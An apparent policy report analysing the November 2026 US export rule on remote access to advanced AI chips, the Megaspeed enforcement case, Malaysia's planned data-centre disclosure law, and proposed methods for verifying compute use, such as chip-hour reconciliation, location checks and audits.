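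BIS's guidance seemed to allow renting chips abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The article says that some of those chips were presumably smuggled to China, but that smuggling seemed unnecessary when renting appeared to be legal.

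The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists its exceptions, which covered 18 allies and orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies could also apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they accepted limits on where they put their chips and reported to BIS.

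The AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The replacement, issued 18 months later in November 2026, formally cancels the earlier rule, including its control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

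### When a supplier needs a licence

The main new provision, section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips involved. A covered company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application on its merits.

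The count appears to cover all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so ten of them with 80 H100s each would exceed the limit. It also includes "linked" data centres, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that operate as a single pool. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting its Chinese business between two buildings that share work. Indirect access also counts. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model on them for a Chinese company, the data centre is serving the Chinese company.

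The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips haven't moved. The data centre itself must get the licence. Suppliers who sell without a licence must warn buyers of this duty.

One exemption covers compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. Anyone who relies on it must report the arrangement to BIS. Cloud providers normally do not inspect what a customer's software does, so the report may just repeat the customer's description of it.

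### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which gives the number of chips at the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform this much 16-bit arithmetic in a year:

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the chips would reach after about 386 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve these times.

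The threshold is very low compared with the one BIS proposed for reports on computing clusters in 2024, which worked out at about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. By the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 758 H100s need about 1.1 MW, so a small data centre could exceed the limit. Newer hardware reaches it with fewer chips, as these figures from National Law Review show:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
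|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Because the threshold measures capacity, neither the supplier nor the data centre has to work out the size of any training run, and no one has to estimate utilisation or decide whether a customer is training a model or only running one. But the threshold also does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips, so a Chinese company could use 757 H100s at one site for years without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

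A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Together those 7,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks. If the customer used them for a single run, the sites might count as linked, but the operators might not know about one another. Ordinary connections between distant sites would slow such a run considerably, but they would matter much less to a customer running many small experiments or serving a finished model.

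### What the seller has to find out

In export law, a company "knows" something if it is aware that the thing is highly probable. Before the new rule, a chip seller could have protected itself by not asking who would use a data centre. BIS now expects the seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to show the agency that information. The checks must establish whether people or companies in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers.

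If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller then needs a licence unless it resolves the doubt another way before the sale.

Take a server maker with an order for 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan, where Chinese customers already use 500. The answer to its questions decides what it must do:

| The data centre's answer | Chinese customers' total | Result |
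|---|---|---|
| Chinese customers will get 200 of the new chips | 700 chips, 11.1 million TPP | No licence under section 744.24 |
| They will get 300 | 800 chips, 12.7 million TPP | Licence needed |
| No answer | Unknown | Licence needed unless the seller resolves the doubt |

In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licensing certain chip sales to China in a similar but narrower rule, published in the Federal Register. It required buyers to screen their remote users and keep out prohibited ones. The November rule applies customer checks to data centres worldwide, whoever owns them.

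Most of the information stays with the seller. BIS would see a data centre's customer checks if it asked for them or the seller applied for a licence, but section 744.24 sets no schedule for sending them in. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have given BIS a report on each large foreign training run within 15 days. Under the new rule, an official who wanted to know how much compute a Chinese company was renting across Asia would have to collect files from many sellers and add up the figures.

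The seller also has a commercial reason to accept a weak answer, since it may lose the order if it insists on a stricter one. The presumption reduces this temptation when a data centre does not answer. It does little against a plausible false answer, because the rule gives the seller no right to inspect the data centre's billing records.

### Existing rentals and monthly reports

Data centres that already rented a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027, 29 days after comments close. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide.

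The rule does not define a significant volume, although A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to expect that anything above 12,000,000 TPP qualifies (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Operators that carry on without a licence face "future export restrictions", but WilmerHale found no clear statement of which existing prohibition they would be breaking. An operator that wants more chips still has good reason to apply, but one that is satisfied with what it has might wait to see whether BIS acts.

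Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the quantity or use. BIS considers the risk of diversion (passing goods on to someone not allowed to have them) unusually high in these countries. If the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the supplier can report to BIS every month instead of getting a licence.

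The reports are due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review (2026), they must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its export classification and its TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

BIS could use these reports to keep a running total of the chips delivered to American-owned data centres in each country. It would know the data centres' capacity but not how they were used, since the reports do not include rented hours or workloads. Only suppliers report deliveries, so BIS could not check each one against a receiver's report, as is done with the nuclear database. BIS would also not learn from the reports whether a data centre later sold or moved its chips.

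The limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to American-owned data centres abroad. An American cloud company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can receive chips on the basis of monthly reports, but it needs a licence to rent chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

### Future chips as leverage

BIS can make a foreign data centre operator's access to new chips depend on its answers about its customers. The operator will probably want newer chips in a year or two, and most of the best ones come from companies that must obey US export law. This leverage matters because BIS cannot simply enter a data centre in Malaysia, and a foreign company with no American assets may ignore a fine. BIS can also tell individual suppliers in writing that particular shipments need a licence.

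This gives more leverage over a growing cloud company than over one that already owns enough hardware. The owner of the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP without buying more chips. It could in principle also switch suppliers, though BIS warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, may violate US controls.

BIS has also tried to pressure governments. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. The threat may encourage a government to inspect data centres that American officials cannot enter, but it could also make that government less willing to admit that evasion has occurred.

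The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese developer could rent 20,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24. The rule might therefore send some customers to American cloud providers. That would not necessarily be bad for oversight, since American officials could subpoena a provider's basic customer records. But they would need to know which provider to ask, and BIS never finished the 2024 rule that would have made providers report such customers.

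### The dispute over the 2023 rule

The most contentious part of the November rule is BIS's claim about what an existing control has always covered. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for advanced hardware "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a covered country. Many companies understood this to mean hardware that such a company would receive or own. BIS now writes that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to those cases. In its view, the control also applies if a covered company bought the hardware through someone else or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS advises that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", as quoted by Holland & Knight.

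National Law Review objects that this makes the ban retroactive. BIS's older guidance on cloud services supports that objection, as does the agency's backing of the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale points out that BIS seemed to be asking for a power it now claims it always had.

BIS guidance from June 2026 made matters less clear. It confirmed that suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the chips were meant for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS added that genuine data-centre operators otherwise following the regulations did not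 have to stop using their chips "until further notice". An operator with Chinese customers could easily have taken this as permission to continue serving them.

BIS's reading is most convincing where a company buys chips at the request of one Chinese customer and rents them all to that customer. The company is then close to being a purchasing agent, and "for an entity" describes the sale fairly well. The reading is much less convincing for a general cloud provider whose Chinese share grew from 40% to 55% after it installed the chips. A court might hesitate to punish such a provider for following the agency's published advice. Self-disclosure would tell BIS a lot about past rentals, but a company that discloses comes close to accepting BIS's reading.

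The older control is based on a percentage, while the new one is based on an absolute amount. Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). If a data centre with 20,000 H100s applied that limit to all its capacity, its Chinese customers could rent 9,800 chips. That would satisfy the older control's 50% test but be about 13 times the new threshold.

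The legal authority for the new control is also in doubt. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service, though its statute mainly concerns goods, software and technology. BIS can answer that it is restricting hardware based on how people will use it, as other export controls do. This answer is stronger when a supplier ships new chips than when BIS says a rental contract has "transferred" chips that are already installed.

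Critics can also point to chip sales that the government itself has approved. Lau and colleagues report that, according to records released by a House committee chairman, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200 chip to China. Even so, it is hard to explain why the government would let Alibaba own 75,000 chips but require a licence before a Malaysian company rents it 758. One possible answer is that the buyers had to accept conditions, while renters had accepted none.

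### What Megaspeed shows about enforcement

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, grew by buying Nvidia chips and installing them in Southeast Asia. Company records cited by AP show that its assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export law, and BIS will normally refuse it. The agency cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the listing that a diversion took place. BIS can cut off supplies because of a risk, without having to prove what happened as a prosecutor would.

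The more serious claims remain allegations. American investigators have suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, which the company denies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. Apex, another company on the US export blacklist, belongs to Alibaba and reportedly obtains computing capacity for it in the region. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said the company had never diverted controlled chips.

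Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. According to Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair*, nobody had been charged by mid-November 2026.

If the report about Johor is right, Alibaba rented its compute rather than smuggling chips, and the chips may never have left Malaysia. Whether that broke the law at the time depends on the disputed reading of the 2023 rule. Under the November rule, Nvidia or a server maker would have had to ask about Megaspeed's customers before selling. An answer naming Alibaba would have led to a licence application if the rental exceeded the threshold. Refusing to answer would have had the same effect unless the seller resolved the doubt, but a false answer might have let the sale go ahead.

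Officials also took a long time to act on what they knew. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, and in the meantime Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers.

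The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. Wider policy may also have contributed to the delay. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* cites a Reuters report that the government had held off blacklisting more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing.

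The case also casts doubt on the seller as an independent check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed until 2025. He resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened. American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, and the Justice Department had reached no conclusion by 12 November, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security had been compromised. Even without a personal relationship, a seller has little reason to question a customer buying billions of dollars' worth of chips.

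Confirming that the chips were where Megaspeed said they were required a physical check. American and Singaporean officials carried out a joint on-site inspection in 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. Yet in November 2026 Megaspeed was still promising a "comprehensive census" of its chips, which it had hired an American law firm to carry out. The census may produce a useful list, but Megaspeed will be paying for it while under investigation.

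BIS would need many more visits to check the answers it now expects from data centres. Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centres, so inspecting each one once a year would take about one visit a week. The 758 H100s at the threshold fit into 95 ordinary servers, which inspectors could overlook in a large hall. Even if inspectors counted every chip correctly, they would still need the rental contracts and usage records to find out who was using the chips.

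The listing's reach is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The omission could matter a great deal because companies in Asia make most advanced AI chips. A BIS spokesman replied that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

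### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

On 12 November, four days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also wanted to know where each site was and which companies were behind it. He said some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them.

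The disclosure will cover only chips under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers and that Malaysia's government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in parliament in 2027. Operators may therefore have to answer US questions about their customers by February, well before Malaysian law requires them to report to their own government.

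Many operators would find that difficult. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian bank MBSB, told the newspaper that most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Colocation companies, which provide a building for tenants' own machines, may not know who ultimately uses the compute. The American rule does not distinguish between being unable to answer and refusing to, so an honest colocation company's tenants could lose their chip supplies because the company does not know who their users are. It could avoid this by writing future leases that require tenants to identify their users, though existing tenants might refuse.

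If both governments shared their records, they could compare the number of controlled chips sent to Malaysia, as shown in American suppliers' licences and monthly reports, with the number declared on arrival. Johari has said that American officials can ask his government for confirmation. A match would show only that the chips had reached Malaysia, so finding re-exports would also require records of departures or a later count.

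Electricity figures could provide a rough check on chips after they arrive. By the earlier estimate, a site that has declared 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 MW when they are all busy. If its meter never shows more than 7 MW, half the chips may be missing or idle. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that differences in power draw and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. A smuggler could also replace the missing chips with older machines that use as much power. This would be harder if sites had to declare serial numbers, since inspectors could match particular chips to the import records, but the minister did not say whether the law would require this.

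Malaysia's trade ministry has required extra controls on the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Enforcement has been hesitant. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. After BIS listed the company, he said agencies were verifying the facts and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

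His ministry has told data centres to comply with the American rule while it asks Washington for clarification. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts cited in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. The government therefore has a reason to avoid driving customers away, but also a strong reason to protect its supply of American chips.

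### Chip bills before Congress

Congress could settle some of the arguments about BIS's authority in the annual defence bill for 2027. Lawmakers from both parties want to add provisions from several chip bills, and Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that revised versions were circulating. The House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions. None of the provisions had become law by then.

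According to Lau and colleagues, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A statutory ban would remove much of the doubt about whether export law covers rentals. With the ban alone, BIS would still depend on customer checks by sellers and data centres to find out who was renting.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to support location verification and exporters to report suspected diversion to BIS. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Such checks could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Johor had moved to Shanghai, but they would not detect a customer in Shanghai renting a chip that stayed in Johor.

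## How a custodian's report can be checked

An inspector can count the chips in a Johor data centre and recount them a year later, but nobody can go back and count the operations those chips performed last March. Once a customer has used computing time, the only evidence left is what someone recorded, such as logs, bills, meter readings and saved copies of the model. With nuclear material, a new inspection could correct decades of inaccurate records, as when auditors found a forgotten plutonium source in a college storage area, but a missing or false compute log may be impossible to correct.

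### What carries over from nuclear accounting

The chips last for years, so the methods of nuclear accounting suit them fairly well. A custodian can keep an inventory by serial number, the seller and buyer can both report each delivery, and an agency can ask every holder for a count once a year. The agency can then calculate how many chips a site should have, as the nuclear database calculates expected balances.

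Suppose sellers report delivering 10,240 H100s to a new site and the operator reports 10,000 installed. The other 240 might be spares, broken units or chips that went somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site of this size would replace about 45 chips a year, so breakdowns alone would probably not explain the difference.

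Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nuclear material gives off radiation that border officials can detect, while chips do not. Chips are harder to trace in that respect, but fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so an inventory could begin at the factory.

Accounting for use is more difficult. A provider and its customer can both report a rental, but the customer may copy the hours from the provider's invoice, and then the two reports will agree even if the invoice is wrong. The comparison is stronger evidence if the customer has kept its own logs. An annual confirmation letter also works less well for use, because the provider can only consult the same records again.

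Each chip can run for at most 24 hours a day, so a regulator with a reliable chip count can calculate all the chip-hours available at a site and subtract those accounted for in the reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A regulator can use the same calculation to test whether a reportable run is missing from a custodian's reports.

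*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, favors accounting for compute rather than electricity or data, because electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track. It also separates reports on who owns chips from reports on how people use them. A regulator needs both, since a perfect account of one site's chip-hours would not reveal a second, undeclared site.

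### The available checks

The table compares the main checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate how hard a check would be to evade, and Ansari rates how close it is to working in practice. The ratings are their own judgements, not test results.

| Check | What it can establish | Avellar and Grunewald on effectiveness | Ansari on readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | A seller's chips went where its papers say | Low | Not rated separately |
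| On-site inspection | The chips are there on that day | High | Usable now |
| Location verification by signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance | High | Near-term |
| Audit of logs and bills | Hours and chips supplied to each customer | Medium | The records already exist |
| Workload classification | A job looks like training | Not rated | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Re-running part of a workload | A declared run took place as described | Not rated | Needs research |
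| Chips that record their own use | Operations performed | Not rated | Needs research |

Ansari observes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, and none has set up an independent technical check on them. The checks that are ready now mostly cover chips and rented hours, while checks that would measure a training run directly still need years of work.

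### Matching sales to installed chips

To trace a shipment, an auditor picks some chips at random and follows them through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald give this method a low rating because people can forge documents and the trail is hard to follow once small resellers abroad are involved. They think it works best for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

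An inspection is more reliable, and inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If 500 of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If only 100 are missing, inspectors have to sample about 300 for the same chance. This assumes that they choose the serial numbers and can recognise a fake. In an indictment this year, American prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China and had replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the identity of the people showing them round and confirm that the machines work. Inspectors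 can also verify the identity of a chip that is switched on by using a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

Officials could also have chips sent to them instead of travelling to inspect them. Under another proposal in the study, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A holder whose chips had left the country would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would first need a central register of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Data centres already swap out broken chips, so a few requests a year would add little work.

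### Location verification

A chip's secret key also makes it possible to check its location remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away.

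The time a chip takes to reply to a server in Singapore would easily distinguish Johor from Shanghai. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor proves much less than a fast one, because an indirect route or a busy network can also cause a delay. Even a fast reply is only as reliable as the server and the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart see protecting the key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

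Developers have already built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. Two estimates of the cost differ, but both seem small beside the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, drawing on the same earlier research, gives less than $1 million over several years.

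The check works only when chips are switched on and connected, so it cannot cover chips in a warehouse or on a ship. It also cannot identify the customer. It helps compute accounting by keeping the chip count correct between inspections, and that count determines how many hours a custodian has to explain.

### Audits of logs and bills

Cloud providers' ordinary business records cover most of what an auditor needs. In what Avellar and Grunewald call a compute provisioning audit, the provider collects its logs of the chips allocated to each customer, together with bills and any measurements of utilisation. It converts each customer's hours into FLOP and checks that the jobs add up to the total hours billed. Twice a year it sends the results and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

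The provider does all the calculations in this design, so the audit depends on how closely someone else checks them. If one computer system produces both the logs and the bills, a false entry could appear in both. An auditor learns more by comparing the logs and bills with records from outside the company, such as the customer's payments and the utility's meter readings. BIS has no system for accrediting auditors and would have to create one.

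Such an audit establishes the number of chips and hours more reliably than the number of FLOP, because the provider may still have to estimate utilisation. It therefore suits the capacity limit in the November export rule better than a threshold based on the size of a training run.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification uses software to look for the signs of training described earlier, such as steady power use and heavy traffic between chips. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested how accurate the method is when a customer tries to disguise its work.

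Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs. It will find 19 of the 20 training jobs, but it will also flag 49 of the other 980. More than two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. That error rate would be acceptable if each warning led to a question to the customer, but not if it led to a fine or a shutdown.

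Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the classifier better examples. An inspector would look at the code once to confirm that the machines were running a finished model for users, and record their power use and traffic at the same time. After that, the inspector would rely on the measurements and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changed. They also propose dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group could still run many finished models, because it only has to send out text, but the slow links would hold back a training run spread over many groups.

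Inspectors could confirm the restriction on links with cameras and visits, without access to code. But it limits what an honest operator can do with its machines, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken it. It seems better suited to a treaty that bans certain training runs than to a law that only requires companies to report them.

### Re-running part of a declared workload

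A developer can support its report of a training run by saving copies of the model during training, along with the data and settings used between copies. A checker picks pairs of consecutive copies at random, repeats the training from the earlier copy, and compares the result with the later one.

Take a declared run of 10^25 FLOP that the developer has divided into 1,000 equal intervals. Repeating 30 of them takes 3% of the original compute, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 200 H100s could perform in about six weeks at 40% utilisation. If the developer has falsified a tenth of the intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 96%:

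1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

The comparison is difficult because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a different arrangement of chips can change the order. A checker must therefore either reproduce the original conditions closely or accept small differences, which leaves some room for a false record to pass. Baker and colleagues describe ways to make finished models give exactly repeatable answers, such as recording the random numbers used and doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. But for training, according to Ansari, current methods are not yet provably secure, and none can handle frontier runs without prohibitive overhead.

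A successful re-run would be strong evidence that the developer had described its declared run correctly, including the model's size and the amount of data. It would also help a regulator estimate how many chip-hours the whole run should have taken. It could not reveal a run that the developer had left out.

### Hardware that records its own use

If chips kept a trustworthy count of their operations, a regulator would not need to estimate utilisation. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and the software that reads them would not stop an owner from changing the figures.

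*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip together with a second processor that can see all data and instructions going in and out. The second processor would sign statements about what the chip had done, and breaking open the enclosure would erase the processor's secret key. Many of these devices could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model had used less than a certain number of FLOP, without giving the exact amount.

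The proposal would solve much of the problem, but it depends on hardware that nobody has made yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be widely adopted. Regulators will have to rely on custodians' ordinary records in the meantime.

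### Reconciling one site's chip-hours

Consider a site with 10,000 H100s over 90 days. The available time is:

10,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 21.6 million chip-hours

Suppose its reports for the period look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (million) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A declared training run on 4,000 chips for 75 days | 7.20 | Developer's report and provider's logs |
| A finished model serving users on 4,000 chips for 90 days | 8.64 | Logs, bills and network traffic |
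| Many small customers | 2.30 | Bills |
| Repairs and tests | 0.96 | Maintenance records |
| Total explained | 19.10 | |
| Unexplained | 2.50 | None |

With the earlier figure for an H100's hourly output and 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours come to:

2.5 million × (3.56 × 10^18) × 0.40 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is too little for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, because even at 100% utilisation the unexplained hours would amount to only 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic, however, they could reach 10^25 FLOP at about 56% utilisation. To rule out such a run in any format and at any utilisation, the regulator would have to reduce the unexplained total to about 1.4 million chip-hours.

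The regulator must also decide how far to trust the 19.1 million hours accounted for in the reports. If it had only the customer's word that 4,000 chips were serving users, it should treat those chips' hours as unverified too. The unverified total would then be 11.14 million chip-hours, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for a second run above the European threshold.

A custodian can also attribute more hours to declared work than the work needed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a custodian could hide other work in the difference between the operations performed and those the job required. If a re-run suggested that the declared training should have taken 5.4 million hours, not 7.2 million, the regulator would have another 1.8 million to ask about. Breakdowns or inefficient software might well explain them.

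The site's electricity use gives a rough test of whether the unexplained chips were idle. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would use about 30 gigawatt-hours in 90 days if every chip were busy. Switching chips off for 2.5 million chip-hours would cut that by about 3.5 gigawatt-hours, which a meter should detect. Idle chips left on would reduce electricity use less and be harder to distinguish from busy ones.

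A remainder of almost 12% justifies questions but doesn't prove a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, with temporary shutdowns or partial penalties for the hardest cases. Here the operator might find that an unbilled internal project or a late batch of chips explains the remainder. Adjusting the ledger before anyone had found the reason would destroy the evidence of a problem, as in the 2004 nuclear write-off.

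### Why totals must be combined

Suppose three providers each run a site like this one, and each has 2.5 million unexplained chip-hours. Each could truthfully report that its remainder was too small for a run of 10^25 FLOP. But the remainders total 7.5 million chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so such a run could be divided among the three providers without any of them detecting it from its own count.

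The total would not prove that such a run had taken place, because the spare hours might belong to unrelated customers or idle machines. But only someone with all three reports would know to ask whether it had. The same applies to declared use, because no provider can see what its customers rent elsewhere.

Stricter limits for each site would help, but regulators would still need to combine reports. Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin because small violations can add up. If the regulator allowed only 10^24 FLOP of unexplained compute per site, each of these sites could leave about 700,000 chip-hours, or 3% of its total, unexplained. Ten sites could then leave 10^25 FLOP unexplained between them. Regulators also need to carry the figures forward, since a run can continue from one reporting period into the next.

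To combine reports, the regulator would need providers to use the same periods, state the type of chip and identify customers in the same way, including subsidiaries with different names. If a provider rents a million chip-hours to a reseller and both report them, adding the reports would count the hours twice. The regulator should treat them as a transfer and compare the two entries, which is one part of nuclear accounting that does work for rented compute.

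### Who could lawfully combine the reports

Providers could share the figures among themselves. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American banks exchange information about suspected money laundering. The Stored Communications Act would allow this, but competition law and customer contracts might not. An independent clearing house could receive the records and return only a warning when a total crossed a threshold, so Google would not learn how much Amazon had rented to Anthropic.

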